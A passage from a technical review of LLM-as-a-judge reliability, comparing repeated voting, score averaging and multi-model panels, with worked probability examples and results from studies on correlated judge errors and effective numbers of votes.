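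These gains are much smaller than the formula gives for an average comparison. If every comparison had a verdict probability of 0.866, three votes would match 95% of the time. The judges actually needed eleven because their verdicts were very stable on some questions and close to even on others. On the 14 questions where the average minority share was below 10%, three votes were enough for 95%. On the other 15, the judges needed fifteen votes to reach 90%, and fifty were not enough for 95%.

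Yagubyan's curve measures agreement with the judge's own majority rather than with the truth. Yagubyan calls the expected minority verdicts on a 100-question benchmark "incorrect outcomes", but the study had no human labels to show that they were incorrect. If a judge prefers the worse answer in 90% of calls, a majority of three votes will match its long-run majority 97% of the time, and will be wrong whenever it does. The reference majority is itself uncertain on close comparisons. If the judge has a 55% chance of giving one verdict, a series of 50 calls has about a 20% chance of favoring the other.

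*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* credits Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) with bounds on how reliably a limited number of votes finds the model's most common answer. A developer can use these bounds to estimate how stable the result is, but the most common answer can still be wrong.

### Counting verdicts, averaging scores and reading probabilities

When a judge can only choose A or B, taking the majority vote and averaging the votes produce the same winner. The two methods can differ when the judge gives scores. Suppose a judge scores each answer five times, giving X 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2, and giving Y a 6 every time. X wins if the developer compares the most common scores, but Y wins on the average, 6 to 5. The average reflects the two calls in which the judge found a serious problem with X.

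A developer may be able to get the average of repeated verdicts from a single call. If the judge gives its verdict as a single token without a rationale, and the service reports that token's probability, then one call gives the exact probability of the verdict at that temperature. An estimate from 100 sampled calls would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points if the true probability were 0.73.

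Wang and colleagues calculated averages from token probabilities in this way. When the judges scored each answer separately, without writing an explanation, using the average instead of the most probable score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. When GPT-4o chose directly between two answers, the gain was smaller, from 89.7% to 90.5%. Many of the gains in scoring came from pairs whose most probable scores were tied, as described earlier.

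In pairwise judging, Wang and colleagues found that when they combined the two answer orders mattered more than whether they used the average. For example, a judge might pick X in nine of ten calls when X comes first and in four of ten when X comes second. Taking a majority for each order gives X one win and Y the other, which is a tie, while pooling all 20 calls gives X a 13 to 7 win. Wang and colleagues pooled token probabilities instead of calls. For Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote an explanation and could declare a tie, pooling before choosing the most probable verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. Pooling preserved the information that the judge's preference was stronger in one order than in the other.

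Reading probabilities works less well when the judge needs to reason. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench when it chose between answers without first writing an explanation. If the judge does write one, the probability of the verdict token is conditional on that one explanation. A developer could sample several explanations and average the resulting probabilities, but when each probability is close to 0 or 1, this is almost the same as counting votes. The case for repeated voting is therefore strongest for judges that reason first. Wang and colleagues did not test voting over many explanations, and they acknowledge the omission.

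*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several ways of combining a judge's scores, but it reworded the prompt for each call, so its results reflect sensitivity to wording as well as sampling. On three datasets, the average score had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.55 with human scores, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for the most common score. A stricter rule, which accepted a score only if more than half of the prompts produced it, had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63.

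The strict rule gives no score to an item when the prompts disagree too much on it, so it presumably leaves out the hardest items. When the researchers used the average for those items, the correlations on the three datasets were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, which were lower than the plain average's correlations on two of them. Leaving out uncertain items may be reasonable, but the higher correlation doesn't mean that the strict rule works better on a full dataset.

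### When more votes reduce accuracy

Self-consistency works well on questions with many possible answers because wrong votes can split among several answers. If a model solves a math problem correctly in 40% of attempts and gives six different wrong answers in 10% each, the correct answer easily wins the vote. When a judge chooses between two verdicts, all its wrong votes go to the same one. If it is right in only 40% of calls, a majority vote is more likely to give the wrong verdict than a single call is.

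A benchmark can contain comparisons of both kinds. Suppose a judge has a 0.8 chance of a correct verdict on half the comparisons and a 0.4 chance on the other half. The table gives its accuracy after voting and the chance that two independent majorities disagree.

| Votes | Accuracy | Disagreement rate between two majorities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40% |
| 3 | 62.4% | 32% |
| 5 | 63.0% | 27% |
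| 11 | 61.7% | 20% |
| 51 | about 54% | about 7% |

As votes are added, the disagreement rate approaches zero and accuracy approaches 50%, because the judge eventually gets every comparison in one half right and every one in the other half wrong. Going from five votes to fifty-one makes the verdicts much more repeatable but considerably less accurate.

The reason for the peak is that two further votes can change the winner only if the existing votes differ by one and both new votes go to the losing side. Going from n to n + 2 votes therefore changes the chance of a correct majority by

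C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m × (2p − 1), where m = (n + 1)/2

The last factor is positive if p is above 0.5 and negative if it is below. Going from three votes to five raises accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on the comparisons with p = 0.8 and lowers it by 3.5 on those with p = 0.4. From five to seven, the gain is 2.5 points and the loss is 2.8, so average accuracy begins to fall. Two extra votes can change the verdict only when the vote is close. By this stage that is rare on the easier comparisons but more common on the harder ones, where extra votes tend to favour the wrong verdict.

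Chen and colleagues derive the number of votes with the highest accuracy for a mixture like this. Let a be the share of comparisons with the higher probability p₁, and let p₂ be the probability on the rest. The best number is

n* = 2 × log[a(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the example above, n* is 5.4, and the nearest odd number of votes is five. But with a different mixture, in which a judge has a 0.65 chance of being right on 40% of comparisons and a 0.1 chance on the remaining 60%, accuracy falls from 32.0% with one vote to 30.4% with three, then rises toward 40% as more votes are added.

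Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy rose and then fell in practice as they went from 2 calls per claim to 1,000. They asked GPT-3.5 to check 500 claims and assign one of four labels to each, which is close to a judge's work. On one claim, the model returned the correct label in 67% of calls, so voting produced that label. On another, it returned the correct label in 34% of calls and a particular wrong label in 56%, so voting produced the wrong one. A newer judge may have fewer claims like the second, but the calculation applies to any judge that has some.

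The best number of votes is hard to find without labels. A developer can learn from repeated calls that a judge returns one verdict 60% of the time, but not whether that verdict is correct. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of extra calls from a small set of questions with known answers. A developer who wants to do the same for a judge must first collect human verdicts on a sample of comparisons.

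### Accuracy in experiments with repeated judging

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested voting on SummaC, a collection of six datasets in which a judge decides whether a summary is consistent with the original article. They ran each of three open-weight judges three times with sampling and once without, and compared the results with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

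| Judge | Average of single runs | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The majority vote of the three runs was more accurate than the average run for every judge, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, it was also more accurate than the best of the three runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for voting. Without sampling, the judges scored only 0.2 to 0.7 points below an average sampled run, which is within about one standard deviation of the variation between runs. These results are for labels on individual summaries, and Haldar and Hockenmaier report no such test of voting for pairs of answers.

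*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared two voting rules. Three inexpensive judges graded 200 proofs of olympiad problems using a reference solution, and Grayzel checked whether their pass or fail decisions matched those of human experts. Each judge later repeated the whole test three times. A proof passed the majority rule if at least two of these three runs passed it, and the unanimous rule if all three did.

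| Judge | Average of the three runs | Majority | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.8% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.5% | 82.4% | 84.9% |

Majority voting added 0.5 to 1.3 points. With about 200 proofs, one point is about two proofs, so these gains could be due to chance. Requiring unanimity added 4.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 3.4 for Gemma-4-31B, two judges that tended to pass flawed proofs, but only 0.7 for the more cautious DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

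The unanimous rule helps lenient judges because it makes them stricter. If a judge passes a flawed proof in 30% of calls, the majority of three passes it 22% of the time, while all three calls pass it less than 3% of the time. The rule also rejects more good proofs. A good proof that passes 90% of single calls passes the majority rule 97% of the time but the unanimous rule only 73% of the time. Strictness helped on Grayzel's sample because human experts had failed 71.5% of the proofs. On a sample with mostly correct proofs, the same rule could lower accuracy. The closest equivalent in pairwise judging is to declare a tie unless every call agrees, which avoids some wrong winners but leaves more comparisons undecided.

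*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports much larger gains. Lail and Markham work for Composo AI, an evaluation vendor with a commercial interest in methods that improve judges, though they have published their code. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, each with a question, one correct response and three worse ones. The judge gave each response a short evaluation and a score from 1 to 10. Lail and Markham collected eight scores per response at a temperature of 1.0, averaged them and chose the response with the highest average. This is closer to G-Eval's method than to a vote on verdicts.

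| Judge | One score | Three scores | Five scores | Eight scores | Cost of eight, relative to one GPT-5.4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 1.2 times |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 0.4 times |

The first three scores produced about 70% of the total gain for each model. The smallest model gained the most, and with eight scores it nearly matched a single score from the largest model at less than half the cost. Lail and Markham requested the eight scores together, so the provider charged for the prompt only once and the total was less than eight times the cost of one score. Averaging also helped Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8% with eight scores, higher than any result in the table.

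Part of the improvement came from breaking ties. Lail and Markham counted an example as correct only if the right response alone had the highest score, so any tie for first place counted as an error. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, ties are common after one call. The average of eight scores can take many more values, which makes an exact tie unlikely. For GPT-5.4, the tie rate fell from 20.4% to 4.5%.

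If every tie in these figures is a tie for first place, GPT-5.4 gave a wrong response the sole highest score in 7.9% of examples with one call and 14.0% with eight. The method therefore turned many ties into correct choices and a smaller number into wrong ones. RewardBench's older rule, which Wang and colleagues used, gives half a point for a tie between two responses. If each tie here earned half a point, GPT-5.4 would score 81.9% with one call and 83.8% with eight, a gain of about 2 points instead of 9.8. That gain is probably too low, because some ties may involve three responses or leave out the correct one, so a fairer treatment of ties would probably give a gain between the two figures.

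Breaking a tie correctly is still useful to a developer who must choose one response. But a pairwise judge that has to name a winner has no ties to break, so the 9.8-point gain is a poor guide to how much voting would help it. The gains of 0.5 to 2.5 points from majority voting in the other two experiments are more relevant, although those judges also graded single texts rather than pairs.

Averaging helped even at temperature zero, where eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. The scores must have varied between calls for the average to make a difference, and Lail and Markham suggest that differences in the server's arithmetic were the cause. Many responses were tied, and a one-point change in a single score is enough to break a tie. Averaging helped more at a temperature of 1.0, while the accuracy of a single score stayed between 71% and 73% at every temperature they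 tried. A developer who plans to average therefore loses little accuracy per call by using the higher temperature.

Repeated scores may also help to identify errors. Lail and Markham tested whether variation among the eight scores predicted a wrong result. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, slightly below Ye and colleagues' result for step-checking verdicts. The signal is weak, as one would expect if judges often repeat their mistakes.

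Adding one sentence to the prompt about what to look for in each category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, also improved accuracy. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7% with one score and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight, at little extra cost. The variation among repeated scores hardly changed, so the sentence mainly helped the judge separate good responses from bad ones. Voting could not have corrected the mistakes that the added sentence prevented, because the judge would have made them on most calls.

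Averaging eight scores still left some categories difficult. On examples that tested whether a response followed precise formatting instructions, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 34.0% to only 44.7%.

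## The view that different models should vote

Having one judge vote repeatedly can't correct a mistake that it makes on most calls. Supporters of panels therefore want several different models to vote on the same comparison. Models from different developers are trained on different data and in different ways, so they may make different mistakes. When one model is wrong, the others can then outvote it.

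Suppose three judges never change their verdicts and each is right on 80% of comparisons. Calling one judge three times still gives 80% accuracy, because all three calls agree. A majority vote of the three judges is right on 89.6% of comparisons if their errors are independent. Otherwise, its accuracy can range from 70%, if each error by one judge coincides with an error by exactly one other, to 100%, if no two judges are ever wrong together. The dispute over panels is therefore mainly about how often different models are wrong on the same comparisons.

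A panel's verdict can be more or less repeatable than a single member's. If each of three members picks answer X in 95% of calls, two calls to one member disagree 9.5% of the time, while two runs of the whole panel disagree only 1.4% of the time. If the third member instead picks Y in 95% of calls, X still usually wins by two votes to one, but a single unusual verdict from either of the first two members gives the win to Y. Two runs of that panel disagree 17% of the time, although each member is as consistent as before. Calling each member several times would fix this but cost more.

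### A panel of three small models

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known panel, PoLL. A 2023 evaluation method had already combined several large models, but Verga and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Cohere, used three small ones: Cohere's own Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual judge.

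Five of the six datasets consisted of questions with known answers. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The panel returned the majority verdict. On the sixth dataset, Arena-Hard, each judge rated how much better one answer was than the other on a scale from 1 to 5. The panel averaged these ratings because three judges with five options often produce no majority.

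For the question datasets, Verga and colleagues measured agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. With p(o) for the observed rate of agreement and p(e) for the rate expected by chance,

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For Arena-Hard, they used each judge's verdicts to rank nine models and correlated the result with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which comes from human votes.

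| Dataset | Command R | Haiku | GPT-3.5 | Panel | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.763 | 0.627 |
| TriviaQA | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.906 | 0.841 |
| HotpotQA, one search | 0.815 | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.867 | 0.830 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | 0.886 | 0.849 | 0.827 | 0.871 | not reported |
| Bamboogle | 0.885 | 0.898 | 0.846 | 0.896 | not reported |
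| Arena-Hard (rank correlation) | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.917 | 0.817 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all four datasets where the table has both. It also beat its own best member on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and Arena-Hard, but fell slightly short on the other three. The best member was Haiku on some datasets and Command R on others, but the panel was always first or second among these judges. Verga and colleagues cite this consistency as part of their case for the panel.

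Most of the panel's margins over its best member are small. On TriviaQA, the panel led Command R by 0.004 on 316 labeled answers. On Arena-Hard, where the lead looks larger, the panel put 32 of the 36 possible pairs of nine models in the same order as the human votes, and Haiku put 31. These counts follow from their scores on Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, which were 0.778 for the panel and 0.722 for Haiku.

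GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions depended partly on the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was relying on its own knowledge instead of matching the answer to the reference. When they told it not to overthink the task, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt lowered GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509 and the panel's to 0.699. When GPT-4 and the panel each use their better prompt, the panel's lead shrinks from 0.136 to 0.038.

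A panel also has an advantage in ranking models. A judge can change the models' order if it overrates some more than others, but not if it overrates them all equally. Verga and colleagues calculated how far each judge's accuracy scores for different models were from the human scores. The standard deviation of these differences was 2.2 percentage points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge. The panel's figure may be lower partly because judges tended to overrate their own answers, and each model in a panel of three has only a third of the votes.

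The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo. Running all three members cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The experiment supports using the panel over a single call to GPT-4, but because it did not include one small model voting three times, it can't separate the benefit of using different models from the benefit of having three votes.

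### What each voting rule corrects

Suppose three members score a comparison from 1 (Y is much better) to 5 (X is much better). Two members give a 4 and the third gives a 1. X wins under majority voting. The average is 3, which is a tie. A rule that requires unanimity returns no winner.

Majority voting removes errors that only a minority of members make, however strongly those members prefer the wrong answer. Averaging reflects how strongly members prefer an answer, so it works well if they express strong preferences mainly when they are right. It also lets a harsh judge and a lenient one offset each other. However, a single member with extreme scores can change the average. The median limits that member's influence. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the median of three open-weight judges' scores to grade German law essays. In the example above, the median is 4, so X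 wins.

Requiring unanimity reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong rejections, as it did in Grayzel's experiment with repeated calls. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested unanimity among different models on code for querying databases. They took the six open models that wrote the best code and formed all 63 possible committees of one to six members. Each committee reviewed 492 queries and accepted a query only if every member judged it correct. Ullah and Serwadda determined which queries were correct by running them on ten databases and comparing the results with those of queries written by people.

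Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best pairs and triples still accepted nearly all the correct queries, but accepted less than about 60% of the incorrect ones. Committees of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones. Adding a second judge helped only modestly. If two judges each accept 60% of incorrect queries and their errors are independent, both will accept only 36%, so the strong judges in this test probably accepted many of the same incorrect queries.

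Ullah and Serwadda chose unanimity partly because a majority can amplify a bias that most members share. Unanimity doesn't remove such a bias either, because the bias leads every member to approve the same bad query. They did not test majority voting, so their results don't show which rule works better.

### The effective number of votes

Researchers measure how much correlated errors reduce a panel's value by calculating its effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information. The formula comes from survey research, where a pollster learns less from interviewing people in the same household than from interviewing strangers.

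Record a 1 whenever a judge is wrong and a 0 whenever it is right. Suppose that this record has variance v for each of k judges, and that the records of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of k records is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of size v and k(k − 1) covariances of size rv, so the variance of the average is

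[kv + k(k − 1)rv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

The average of n independent records has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, this approaches 1/r, so correlation puts a ceiling on what any number of similar judges can contribute.

| Error correlation r | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
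| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of judges in a panel of nine. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, both will be wrong on 9% of items when their errors are independent, but on about 17% when the correlation is 0.391. At that correlation, when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong in 57% of cases instead of 30%.

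The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces random variation in the error rate, but does not determine accuracy. A panel of excellent judges can have about two effective votes and still be right more than 90% of the time. The number also does not show whether the members are equally good, which matters when one judge is much better than the rest.

### Kohli's test with nine judges

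Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets at temperature zero. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. Every item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

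Kohli then estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had erred independently. Kohli measured how often each judge gave each possible label, depending on which label was correct and whether the human annotators agreed a lot, somewhat or very little on the item. A simulation used these rates to draw a random verdict for each judge, 10,000 times per item, and took the majority each time. Within each of the three agreement groups, the simulated judges were individually as accurate as the real ones, but their mistakes were unrelated.

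Kohli also ran the nine judges on 1,000 answer pairs from RewardBench, in random order, to check whether the result held for comparisons.

| Dataset | Best member | Panel | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

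The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated panel, and it never clearly beat its best member. On RewardBench, the panel misjudged 73 of the 1,000 pairs, while its best member, Claude Sonnet 4.5, misjudged 45. On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item.

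All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and their shared verdict was wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A developer who has people check only a panel's split decisions would miss all these errors.

Using different wording or a temperature of 0.5 changed the effective number of votes by at most 0.03. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered that number from 2.18 to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli interprets this as shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. Panels and written rationales may therefore combine less well than hoped, although this evidence comes from a single dataset.

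Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous items rather than from the judges. Only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items had a label that at least 80% of the annotators chose. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators chose the label counted as correct. Even groups of human annotators had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes by Kohli's estimate, which used ten labels per item, so nine was not a realistic target for the models. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation, because the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearer items.

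### Different developers, similar mistakes

The case for panels assumes that models from different developers err differently, but Kohli found that this was barely true on MNLI. Errors had an average correlation of 0.389 between models of different families, compared with 0.437 between the two OpenAI models and 0.435 between the two Llama models. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. Family mattered more on RewardBench, where the correlation was 0.109 higher within families than between them, compared with 0.047 higher on MNLI.

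Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that even different kinds of system often make the same mistakes. They compared three inexpensive language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The judges checked essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria that people had also applied. When Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

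Rao and Callison-Burch point out that most of the judges rated texts lower than the human raters did on six of seven datasets with graded criteria. Unstated conventions among the raters could produce this pattern. If raters customarily give a 4 to work that the written criteria describe as a 3, every judge that follows the criteria will score that work lower than the raters do. Voting can't correct this shared difference, but a developer could correct it by adjusting the scores.

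Using more judges and newer models did not raise the number of effective votes either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three language-inference datasets. By Kohli's formula, the 32 judges had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. A somewhat different panel of 32 had 1.68 when classifying 1,000 internet comments as toxic or not.

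Li and colleagues argue that the count depends on what the panel is for. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. Kohli's measure counts the second and third labels as equally wrong, even though three times as many people chose the second. Li and colleagues instead compared the panel's mix of labels with the human mix. On the three datasets, the 32 judges approximated the human mix about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn human labels would have. They estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would not raise these figures above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Their measure suits a developer who wants to know how divided people are, while Kohli's is better suited to deciding which of two answers wins.

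Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate judges do not form the best panel. They calculated the accuracy of every possible panel of five and of seven judges on all four datasets, then tried to improve the panel of the most accurate individual judges by replacing one or two members. In all eight cases, some replacement raised both the panel's accuracy and the diversity of its errors. When they chose replacements for diversity, the judges they removed ranked among the top six in individual accuracy and those they added ranked 15th or lower. These weaker judges helped the panel more than the stronger ones they replaced because their mistakes overlapped less with those of the other members.

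These replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, or by 0.7 to 2.7 when Li and colleagues chose for accuracy instead. They acknowledge that they measured the gains on the same items they had used to choose the panels. For a panel of five, they searched through 3,645 candidates, and a gain of 0.1 points is one item in 1,000. Some of these gains would probably disappear on new items.

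### One model several times or several models once

If different models' votes aren't very independent, that alone is not a reason to poll one model repeatedly instead, because calls to the same model are usually even more alike. Repeated calls can be independent on a given comparison, but their errors are correlated across a benchmark because the judge is usually right on some comparisons and usually wrong on others.

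Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this correlation on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. They sampled repeated votes from each model at a temperature of 0.7. The correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for four Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, five votes from a Qwen3 model are worth at most 1.05 independent votes, and five votes from a MiniMax model are worth 1.3 to 1.4. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

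Yang and colleagues then predicted how accurate repeated voting would be. They assumed the judge's chance of being right varies from one comparison to the next and follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. They set its mean to the accuracy of single votes and its spread to match the measured correlation. The typical error of these predictions was 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM, another set of human-labeled comparisons. When they assumed the votes were independent, the typical errors were 7.8 and 9.3 points.

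Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing model families is not enough to make the errors independent when all members use the same prompt. However, they ran the panels at a temperature of 0.1 and the one-model votes at 0.7, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using different models.

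In a rough comparison, panels of different models still provide more new information than repeated calls to one judge. At the correlation of 0.440 that Kohli measured on RewardBench, five different models are worth 1.8 independent votes, more than five calls to any judge in Yang and colleagues' test. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the two studies used different models and comparisons. The extra information improves verdicts only if the added models are good enough judges.

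### Whether a panel can beat its best member

A weak member can lower a panel's accuracy even if its errors are independent. Suppose one judge is right on 90% of comparisons and two others are right on a share b. With independent errors, the majority is right with probability

b² + 2 × 0.9 × b(1 − b)

The first term covers comparisons that both weaker judges get right, and the second covers those that the best judge and exactly one weaker judge get right. The panel is right 92.8% of the time for b = 0.8 and 86.8% of the time for b = 0.7. It beats its best member only if b is above 0.75, and correlated errors raise that threshold.

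In Kohli's experiment, removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it the most, by 1.3 points. Gemini was more accurate than four other members, but it often made the same errors as Claude and GPT-4o, so the three together could lead the panel to a wrong verdict.

One possible solution is to give better judges more weight. Kohli weighted each vote by the judge's accuracy, which raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and did not change it on the other datasets. A second method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without using correct labels. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI to 70.7%. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with similar errors, raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

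Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation, but the failure of accuracy weights is weaker evidence for this than it seems. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the weights were nearly equal. The four best judges together weighed less than the five worst, so the weights couldn't reverse any five-to-four vote. They could do little more than break ties, and Kohli counted 11 ties on MNLI. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on RewardBench it beats the majority by 2.8 points.

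Supporters of panels can reply that a developer doesn't know which judge is best before collecting human labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but a developer who chose it for MNLI on that basis would have got 68.3% accuracy, 3.7 points less than the panel. A judge picked at random would have averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points less than the panel. A developer would need about 1,600 labeled items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between Claude and the best judge on MNLI, Qwen3-32B, at the 5% significance level, if the two judges' errors correlate at the panel's average of 0.391.

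This reply is strongest when the judges are similarly accurate, but then choosing the wrong one also loses the least accuracy. On SNLI, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points, and a developer could probably have found this with a few hundred labels. Developers who use a judge for an important evaluation often label some comparisons anyway to check that it works, and they can use the same labels to choose the judge.

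A second reply is that most of this evidence comes from language inference, where a judge classifies pairs of sentences, rather than from comparisons of open-ended answers. Kohli acknowledges that correlation may differ on other tasks. The results on RewardBench weaken this reply, because the nine judges had slightly fewer effective votes there than on the inference datasets. But each RewardBench pair has a known better answer, and the best judges pick it more than 95% of the time. It isn't clear whether judges are as correlated on comparisons where informed people disagree, such as two competent essays with different styles. Kohli also found that all nine judges favored the first answer to some extent, so part of the correlation on RewardBench may come from shared position bias, which judging each pair in both orders would remove.

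The earlier experiment by Verga and colleagues may seem to contradict Kohli's. Their panel, PoLL, beat its best member on three of six datasets and finished 0.002 to 0.015 behind on the other three. Kohli incorrectly explains the difference by saying that PoLL's evaluation compared the panel with the average individual judge. Verga and colleagues list every member's result, and their main comparison is with GPT-4, which was not a member. PoLL's three members were close in strength, with kappas that differed by 0.023 on Natural Questions, and a panel has the best chance of beating its best member when the members are close. Together, the two experiments suggest that a panel usually comes close to its best member and sometimes passes it, but can fall well behind when one judge is much better than the others.

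*GradeLegal* (2026) found a larger benefit from combining models. It tested 27 models on grading German law exams and measured their agreement with expert graders using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Combining models improved agreement by up to 0.15 over the best member. A panel has more room to improve on graded scores than on a choice between two answers, because averaging a score that is too high with one that is too low can produce the right grade even if no member gave it. Since 0.15 is the largest gain, it does not show what a developer should expect from a panel chosen before seeing the results.

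### A fair test

To settle the question, researchers would have to choose the panel before the test. They could use one set of human-labeled comparisons to select the members, the voting rule and the best single judge, and then measure accuracy on a second set. This would prevent the unfair advantage that a panel or a single judge gets when researchers select it for its results on the test items.

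A panel should also be compared with alternatives that cost the same. For the price of a panel of three small models, a developer might call one of them three or more times, or call a larger model once. Several replies from one model can share a single charge for the prompt, as in Lail and Markham's experiment, while a panel incurs a separate prompt charge for each model. Including all these options would show whether a panel's gains come from using different models or just from additional votes.

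If the panel and the best judge disagree on 10% of comparisons, a test needs about 2,000 labeled comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy. Several people should label each comparison, so that researchers can report separately on those with a clear winner and those where people disagree. Every judge should see each pair of answers in both orders. Running the test twice would also show whether the panel repeats its verdicts more often than a single judge does, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

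## How often verdicts change, and on which comparisons

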